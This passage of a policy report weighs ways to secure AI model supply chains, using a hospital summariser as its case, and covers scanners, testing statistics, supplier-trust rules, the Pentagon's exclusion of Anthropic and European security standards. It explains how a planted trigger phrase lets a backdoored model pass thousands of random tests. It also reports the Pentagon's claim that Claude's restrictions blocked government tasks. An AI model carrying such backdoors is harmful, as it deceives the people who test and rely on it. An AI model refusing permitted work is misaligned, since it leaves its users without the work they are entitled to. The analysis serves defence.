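A clean result may also mean that the scanner could not read the file. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working exploits to test the scanners on its hub. Two exploits in the Skops format received the final label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format. Yet 39 of the 53 practitioners whom the same researchers surveyed said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. The hospital's staff should therefore record which scanners could read each file, as well as whether any raised an alarm.

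### What 3,000 clean tests show

Malware scans look for harmful code, so the hospital needs behavioural tests to learn what the weights do. Suppose it draws *n* records at random from the kind it will process, has the model summarise them, and finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

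(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. For a hospital that produces 200,000 summaries a year, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 200 bad ones. To lower the bound to one in a million, the hospital would need three million clean tests.

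The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody notices each failure. Tests on records from one quiet ward provide little evidence about performance in the emergency department. If reviewers spot only half of the bad summaries, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Now suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the model leave out allergies whenever a record contains a certain odd phrase, which appears by chance in one record in ten million. The probability that none of 3,000 random records contains the phrase is 99.97%, so the model will almost certainly pass. The bound is still correct, since the model fails on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary records. But the attacker can put the phrase into a patient's referral letter, and the model will then fail on that patient's record every time.

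The 3/*n* bound applies to the average failure rate over records drawn at random, but an attacker has no reason to choose records at random. The hospital has tested no records that contain the phrase, so *n* is zero for those records and their failure rate could be anything up to 100%.

Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either. A language model typically has a vocabulary of around 100,000 word pieces, which makes 10^15 possible sequences of three. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so the search may be easier than that. Skilled testers can also guess what an attacker would want and look there first. That makes a discovery more likely, but finding nothing still doesn't yield a number like 3/*n*.

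The same caution applies to the malware scanners. DITTO missed none of 92 malicious files, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on its miss rate, but only if future attacks resemble those files. They may not, because attackers can download a free scanner and keep altering a file until it passes.

### What better tools might add

Supporters of examination admit most of this. Microsoft calls testing for known behaviours "relatively straightforward" and considers assurance against unknown manipulation the harder and more important problem. Its researchers have built a scanner that searches a model's weights for likely triggers without knowing them in advance. If such tools worked reliably, the hospital's staff could fill the gap in their tests by adding the suspected triggers and seeing what the model does. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence. A later section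 discusses how well such methods work.

NCSC-NZ also expects explainability methods, which show which parts of an input most affect a model's output, to become a key tool as they mature. If these methods showed that a summary depended heavily on one odd phrase, a reviewer would have a reason to investigate. NCSC-NZ warns, however, that the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify, and tells users to assess a tool themselves before relying on it. Few hospitals could do that without a collection of malicious models to test it on.

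Microsoft examines the most prominent models it hosts for customers. It scans them for malware, software vulnerabilities, backdoors and signs of tampering. For DeepSeek R1, a widely publicised Chinese model, it also had experts read the source code and attack the system as an adversary would. Even so, it tells customers that "no scans can detect all malicious action", and that their confidence in a model should depend above all on how much they trust its provider.

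## Third view: a component is secure when its supplier can be trusted

Microsoft advises that confidence in a model should depend above all on trust in its provider, which is close to the third view. Signed records can't show what a supplier intended, and tests can't rule out a trigger that nobody thought to try. People who hold this view therefore ask who made the component, what the maker would lose by tampering with it, and which government could order the maker to do so.

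Some simple probability shows why the maker matters. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the models from one kind of supplier contain a backdoor, and that a buyer's test catches a backdoor with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean test, the chance that the model has a backdoor is

*q*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *qd*).

If the test catches only one backdoor in ten, a supplier who started at 1% is still at about 0.9% after passing, and one who started at 0.01% is at about 0.009%. The first is still about a hundred times as risky as the second. If the test caught 99% of backdoors, the riskier supplier would fall to about 0.01%, where the safer one started. So the weaker the tests, the more the decision depends on the supplier. Nobody knows *q* for any real supplier, and governments mostly rely on things they can look up, such as where a company has its headquarters and who owns it.

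### The House chairs and the Huawei precedent

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, argued for judging models by whether their supplier can be trusted in a joint report of 20 November 2026. Garbarino's Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the Cursor coding tool. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

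The chairs worry most about hidden derivatives. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. The hospital's small supplier could easily be an American firm that tuned one of the many derivatives of China's Qwen models, and the product's name would not show this.

The chairs also argue that buyers underestimate the cost of replacing a supplier. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural phone carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to find than equipment on a cell tower. They add that Chinese developers are running at a loss with state support, that some new licences require large commercial users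 to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

The underlying fear is that a government could compel a supplier to help it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so even a well-intentioned Chinese developer might have to cooperate.

The Huawei precedent fits some uses of AI much better than others. Network equipment depends on its maker for updates and repairs, so a government could order the maker to act years after a carrier installed it. An AI company's online service is similar because the customer's data passes through the company's machines and the company can change the model at any time. A downloaded model has no such link. A government could make the developer plant a backdoor before release or in the next version, but it could not alter the copy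 already on the hospital's machines. The chairs say that replacing derivatives can take months, but that is far less disruptive than rebuilding a phone network.

Some of their evidence concerns a different danger, that of criminals using powerful models. They describe breaches at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These breaches are not evidence that a company running DeepSeek's weights would itself be compromised, and a ban on American companies using the weights would not have stopped the attacker.

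The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley, they include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, creating an AI bill of materials, and setting a standard for where models come from. The ban depends on the last two measures, because nobody can enforce a rule about a model's maker if the product has no record of where its model came from.

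### How American law defines a risky supplier

Two American statutes let officials exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Congress passed the older one in 2010, for the Pentagon's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies to federal agencies more widely. They look alike, but a few differences in wording became very important in 2026:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (from 2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (from 2018) |
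|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its operation |
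| Warning to the supplier | None in the statute, though Congress must receive notice | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |

Under either statute, the official must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Both definitions apply if somebody *may* interfere with a component, even without proof that it is faulty.

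The 2018 act also provides for orders that apply across many agencies. An interagency council sets the criteria and recommends the orders, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* by the American law firm Venable. An exclusion order keeps a supplier or product out of new purchases, while a removal order takes a product out of systems that already use it. The heads of homeland security, defence and national intelligence can then issue the orders, each for their own group of agencies.

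Congress can also skip this process and name a company. The best example is *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, available in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The act gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems. The term means AI developed by DeepSeek or its Chinese parent, High Flyer, including successor models. It also covers AI from entities that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20%.

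The section bars contractors from using this AI to perform defence contracts but does not restrict its use in their other business. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, security testing, military operations such as counterterrorism, and mission-critical functions.

The same section defines a broader group, the "covered artificial intelligence company". A company that provides AI models or applications belongs to it by meeting any one of these conditions:

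- It is on the Commerce Department's consolidated screening list, or on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military.
- It is domiciled in a "covered nation", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- It is subject to unmitigated ownership, control or influence by one of those countries.

The Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance to exclude models from these companies that pose a national security risk. The models are not automatically banned, and contractors are affected only if the Secretary issues the guidance. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, merges the two groups and so makes the ban look much broader than it is. It also mentions the act's separate section on AI security standards, which this report discusses later.

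The statute doesn't mention derivatives. An American firm's light fine-tune of a DeepSeek model is probably still AI "developed by" DeepSeek, since most of the work is DeepSeek's. It is much less clear whether the statute covers a model that merges DeepSeek's weights with others, or one trained only on DeepSeek's outputs. A model does not always have a single country of origin. DeepSeek, for example, has released versions of Llama, the American company Meta's model, that it trained on outputs from its own R1 model.

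### Wider bans, in Washington and Brussels

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would extend the country test beyond defence. The interagency council would publish a list of AI from developers tied to the same four countries, and federal agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exception. A developer could have a product removed by showing that it did not come from such a company. In November 2026 the House chairs were still recommending a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work, which suggests that no such general ban was yet in force.

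Other recent American measures inform buyers without forbidding anything. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber agency CISA published a joint advisory that month, and the House chairs drew on it.

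The European Union may go further than the United States, where the law mostly applies supplier tests to government buyers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that covers information technology in general. The Commission could designate a country as posing cybersecurity concerns. Suppliers based there or controlled from there could then count as high-risk, and the EU could keep their components out of important systems in critical sectors, including health. A European hospital might then have to follow this kind of supplier test. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the proposal becomes law.

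### The Pentagon excludes Anthropic

People usually discuss these rules with foreign adversaries in mind. In 2026 the Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. The Department of War vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated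 the surveillance AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, replied that other vendors had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even outside their defence work. The company received formal notice on 4 March.

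The department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. His technical concerns were that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected to the company's conduct. In his account, the risk became unacceptable during the contract negotiations because Anthropic insisted on restrictive terms, wanted an approval role in operational decisions, became hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during an active operation.

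Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the 2018 act must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The two courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government no longer relied on the claim of backdoor access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was "trust". She held that the company did not meet the older statute's definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated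 against it for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the department had considered. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract permitted Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. The majority held that Anthropic had a fair chance to contest the decision, and that the department had excluded it for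 refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority read the 2018 act. To "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully, with no bad motive, so the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the act at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce licence terms the department finds unreasonable.

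The courts split partly because they applied statutes with different wording. Lin applied one about what "an adversary" might "subvert", while the appeals court applied one about what "any person" might "manipulate". That difference doesn't explain why one court saw retaliation for speech and the other saw an ordinary disagreement over a contract.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier argues that the judges relied on a dictionary, although Congress's own statements point to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse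 expects the full court to take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's case tracker, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in November. Lin's ruling has set aside the designation under the older statute, but the exclusion under the 2018 act stands.

### A risk finding without a faulty component

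The Pentagon cleared Claude for sensitive work in 2025 and excluded it in 2026 without identifying any tampering. A criterion based on trust in the supplier allows this because it requires no finding about the component itself. It also leaves the supplier with little defence. The government retreated from the claim about backdoor access, which Anthropic could answer with evidence, but no test result could rebut the claim that the department had stopped trusting the company.

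The department's better argument was about availability. A buyer needs to know whether a component will work when it matters, which depends partly on the supplier's terms. If the hospital's summariser refused to process records that mention drug overdoses, it would be useless to the emergency department however secure its weights were. But the hospital could find that out by testing the model on such records. The department could also have measured the refusals behind the appeals court's reasoning. In the one incident Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

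The case also mixes up two decisions that need different amounts of justification. Any buyer may decline a supplier it doesn't trust, and Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. Declaring a company a national security risk, however, affects everyone else who deals with it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to deal with the company in their unrelated business, as Hegseth first did. The 2019 Huawei ban was that broad, but Venable notes that Congress had explicitly authorised it.

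### The defence of open weights

The main industry objection to supplier-based rules is that they could cut companies off from useful models for little gain in security. On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, published a joint statement against premature restrictions on open-weight models. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Microsoft figures cited in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

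*Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, summarises the signatories' argument for open weights. Users can keep control of their data, test and adapt a model, and avoid depending on one provider. Many independent teams can look for flaws and fix them. Closed models are not inherently safe, since a few providers could become single points of failure. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reports a further warning that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems.

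The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to American lawmakers in December. According to the group, companies in many sectors benefit from open-weight models, partly through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Supporters of supplier rules reply that the problem starts with low cost. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. The Huawei case supports this. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest in open models, because they host the models or sell the chips that run them.

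The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the July statement defends open weights in general and the House chairs want an American open-weight programme. They disagree about what companies should do until good American alternatives exist. The chairs concede that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance the market demands, so a ban would make companies pay more or accept worse models in the meantime. Whether a ban is worth that depends partly on whether Chinese models behave worse, which a later section examines.

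Anyone can inspect open weights, but the benefit is easy to overstate because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its numbers. Openness still helps because a buyer can run a backdoor scanner only on weights it holds. In the formula above, open weights can raise *d*, the chance of catching a backdoor, while a trustworthy supplier lowers *q*. The hospital might have to choose between running a model derived from a Chinese one on its own machines and using an American company's online service. If it ran the model itself, it would worry about what someone had planted before release, but it could test a fixed copy for as long as it liked. The online service would require it to send patient records outside the building, and the supplier could change the model or its terms at short notice.

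## Fourth view: a component is secure when it was made under an audited standard

People who hold the fourth view want AI makers to follow published practices for handling data, models and suppliers, and somebody else to check that they do. Hospitals similarly rely on drug manufacturers to follow agreed rules for making medicines, and on inspectors to visit the factories, rather than analysing every pill they hand out.

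The best argument for this view is that buyers cannot inspect everything themselves. A hospital could not examine every package its software depends on, but one audit of a developer can serve all its customers. A written standard is also fairer to suppliers than a judgement about trust, because a company that fails an audit can learn which requirement it missed and fix the problem.

The comparison with medicines is limited because drug makers also test samples from each batch against a chemical specification, and nobody has an equivalent test for hidden behaviour in a model's weights. An AI standard therefore has to rely more on the production process for assurance.

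### What the European baseline requires

ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, usually called EN 304 223, in 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and each contains numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an organisation can ignore the recommendations and still conform.

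Duties depend on roles. A "Developer" creates or adapts a model, and a "System Operator" builds it into an organisation's systems and runs it. The small firm that tuned the hospital's summariser is a Developer, and the hospital is a System Operator. If the hospital quantised the model itself, that would count as adapting it, and the hospital would probably take on a Developer's duties too.

These are the provisions that matter most for the supply chain:

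| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Outside components and providers | Assess the AI-specific risks and carry out due diligence | Ensure that the provider follows the standard |
| Public training data | Document how the developer obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it | Record the address of each web page and the time of collection |
| Design records | Keep an audit trail, and publish hashes of model components supplied to others | Give the records to the organisations that run the system |
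| Testing | Test before release, re-run evaluations on released models, and test again before deployment | Use independent security testers, and share the developer's findings |
| Updates | Supply security fixes where possible | Test a major update as if it were a new model |
| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for anomalies, including signs of poisoning |

Much of what the hospital would want is in the right-hand column. To conform, the small firm must keep records of its design and training data but need not show them to the hospital, and the hospital must keep logs but need not read them. A careful buyer could write the recommendations for the firm into the contract.

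Most requirements concern activities and documents. A developer can satisfy the provision on public data by listing its sources fully and accurately, even if one source is poisoned. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". They can later use the list to check whether a reported attack affected their data. One provision does describe an outcome, that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, but it sets no pass mark and does not specify how strong an attack they must withstand. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives assessors guidance on evaluating systems against the standard.

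The most lenient provision in EN 304 223 covers poorly documented models. An operator may use one if it can justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier exists. It must also assess the risk, add safeguards and share the paperwork with users. The promotion gate that Tan and colleagues proposed would instead quarantine such a model until better evidence arrived. ETSI also concedes that some of the duties on developers are less applicable to open-source models, the kind the hospital found on the hub.

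### What NIST and ISO add

NIST's voluntary secure development practices for AI, SP 800-218A, add AI-specific tasks to its general framework for secure software development. NIST recommends that developers check data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering before training, track where the data came from, and state which parts have no known origin. ETSI also requires developers to clean and check data, but it doesn't ask them to state which parts have no known origin, though buyers would find this useful. For a model made by someone else, NIST recommends verifying its integrity and provenance, then scanning and testing it before use.

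NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the institute's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework lists outcomes and lets organisations choose the methods. One outcome is that an organisation understands, records and monitors the risks from each supplier throughout the relationship. This outcome concerns how the organisation is managed, so the hospital could achieve it in full and still install a model with a backdoor.

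ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards bodies, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. Its controls include a documented process for recording where data came from and another for checking that suppliers' products fit the organisation's approach to responsible AI. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why. ISO/IEC 27001, the older and better-known standard for information security, works in much the same way and has its own supplier controls. ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance on attacks against AI systems.

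The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard for the EU's AI Act. The Commission found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO standards define risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore evidence that a supplier manages its AI work in an orderly way, but it does not establish that the hospital's patients are safe.

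### The draft standard for Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its fifth paragraph deals with outsiders who try to alter how a system behaves, including by poisoning its training data or pre-trained components. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the matching standard, prEN 18282, and circulated a draft in May 2026.

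According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft covers data poisoning and model poisoning separately. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It also has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning and on acceptance criteria. It is meant to give "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard is adequate. If the final text provides those criteria, it will go further than EN 304 223.

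The introduction, however, allows a provider to use an alternative where a technique is not reasonably attainable and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks, and it leaves the ordinary security of servers and networks to other standards. It also addresses attacks by "unauthorized third parties", which would not include a provider who sabotaged its own product. Like SLSA, it therefore mainly helps buyers whose supplier is honest.

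Once the Commission has approved a standard of this kind and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the part of the law it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). ETSI's baseline does not carry this presumption, and Estonia's national catalogue lists no directive or regulation for it. A supplier could meet all 13 principles and still have to show separately that it complies with Article 15.

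### From a British code to a European standard

EN 304 223 began as government advice. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British trade association techUK, traces the standard to two documents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American agency CISA published guidelines for secure AI development in 2023, and the British government published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025.

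ETSI's committee on securing AI turned this material into a technical specification, ETSI TS 104 223, in April 2025. To become a European Standard, the text also needed review and approval by national standards organisations, which CADE identifies as the main difference between the two versions. These organisations reviewed and voted on the draft between 8 September and 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted it on 8 December. The national organisations then had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The explanation of one definition in the final text still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects, apparently a leftover from the British original.

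The journey from British code to European Standard took a little over ten months. The standards for the AI Act have taken far longer, partly because they have to support legal obligations. The process runs like this:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular articles of the law. It first did so in May 2023.
2. **Drafting.** A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the text in working groups. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, counts about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. Commission officials attend and advise but do not draft.
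3. **Enquiry.** National bodies collect comments from the public and vote. They have 12 weeks, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. For the Article 15 draft, Germany's national body took public comments until 15 July 2026 and sold copies from €149.80, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows.
4. **Formal vote.** The national bodies approve or reject the revised text.
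5. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the result against the law and decides whether to publish the reference. Its checklist calls for reproducible tests, and for requirements on the product's properties instead of the company's competence or resources.
6. **Objection and revision.** The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a published reference, and the committee can write a new version.

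The checklist in step 5 is awkward for the fourth view. The Commission wants standards that describe a secure product, but the experts have few reproducible tests for hidden backdoors, so they will probably describe good working practices instead. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of their main complaints concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements.

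The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines for the standards, in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the quality management standard in October 2026, but the others were still in development. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

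To catch up, the two bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them again. If an enquiry went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and hold any comments over to the next version. They could therefore publish a standard with a gap that a reviewer had pointed out during the enquiry. The quality management standard did go through a formal vote, which closed in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC.

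The rules for making standards may also change soon. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes a Commission proposal to replace the regulation this procedure is based on.

### What each assessor sees

Someone has to check whether the maker of a component followed the standard. The cheapest check is self-declaration, in which the maker assesses its own work and signs a statement. The maker can see everything, including the weights, the data and the shortcuts its engineers took, but it also has the strongest reason to overlook those shortcuts. The AI Act relies on self-assessment for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to collect signed statements from software suppliers, based on NIST's secure development framework. In January 2026 it withdrew that mandate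 and let each agency decide what evidence to demand.

In third-party certification, a supplier pays an outside firm to audit it. For ISO/IEC 42001 or 27001, auditors read policies, interview staff and look at a sample of records. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The auditors judge the management system, so they have no particular reason to run the model or search its training data. The supplier also chooses which parts of its business to certify. If the small firm showed the hospital a certificate, staff should check that it covers the team that tuned the summariser, since it might cover only the firm's hosting business.

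Assessors with legal powers can see more. For some high-risk systems, including many in regulated products such as medical devices, the AI Act requires an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation authorised by a government to do this work. The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have failed, and must give reasons for asking. In many of these assessments, the notified body will probably never obtain the weights, so it could not run a backdoor scanner on them.

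Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law was signed in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. They could give the hospital some information about the developer of a base model, if that developer is large enough and the law applies to it. They would not cover the small firm that tuned the model or the community account that quantised it.

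The Pentagon already combines these methods in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for contractors. Companies that handle only basic contract information assess themselves, many of those with more sensitive information need an outside assessor, and government staff assess those doing the most sensitive work. The 2026 defence act that removes DeepSeek from military systems also requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover supply chain risks such as data poisoning and build on existing schemes such as this certification.

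### A good process can still produce a bad model

The main objection to signed records applies to audits too. If the small firm fully followed EN 304 223 but its cleaning and tests missed some poisoned text, an auditor would find every document in order, and the hospital would still receive a model with a backdoor.

Defenders of standards can fairly reply that no other view is certain to catch this case either. A good process also makes some failures less likely, such as loading an unscanned file or losing track of which version is in use, and these can happen without a skilled attacker. Standards also help after a failure. EN 304 223 requires an inventory of components, an incident plan and a recovery plan, so a conforming hospital should at least know where the bad model is running. These are good reasons to use standards, but they support only the claim that a clean audit shows the supplier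 took reasonable care, which is weaker than the claim that the component is secure.

Critics also complain that standards lag behind attacks. Europe's record supports them, since the Commission asked for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and the one on cybersecurity was still a draft three years later. ETSI was much quicker, mainly because it started from an existing code and kept the wording general. General wording also stays relevant longer. EN 304 223 does not mention the chat-template backdoors that Fogel and colleagues demonstrated in 2026, but it recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration, which should cover an altered template. However, a general provision gives an auditor little to check. If the standard named the template, the auditor could ask to see it and compare it with the original. A committee that wants precise checks will have to revise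 them often, and the European process is badly suited to that.

### Who writes the text

Another objection is that large companies shape standards to suit themselves. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's working papers, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

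The European Commission replied that technical drafting needs people from industry, who will also be the main users of the standards. It cited a survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It added that a small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU also contributes an average of about €1.37 million a year to consumer representatives and €366,000 to the trade union confederation for their work across all fields of standardisation.

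The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. The Commission holds no official figures on whom the experts represent, and the committee's membership list omits their employers. The "independents" could include consultants who work for large technology companies, and the campaigners wanted to find out whether they did. The committee's code of conduct also stops participants from revealing, without consent, who said what in meetings. So the charge of dominance remains unproven, and outsiders have no good way to test it.

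In April 2026 Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, asked for a meeting to explore whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's office announced that Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

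A buyer's practical worry is that companies with a say in drafting a standard will prefer duties they already meet or can document cheaply. EN 304 223 often makes keeping a record compulsory but sharing it optional, which would suit such companies. This would also suit a committee that wanted small developers to be able to comply, so a buyer can't tell from the text alone who influenced it.

### Do certificates reduce breaches?

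The AI standards are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on breaches, so the evidence must come from older schemes. The most favourable figure concerns Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic protections such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The British government says organisations with those controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of the difference is probably because careful organisations are more likely to sign up. The scheme also deals with common attacks that have well-understood defences, while no defence against hidden backdoors is as reliable as a software update.

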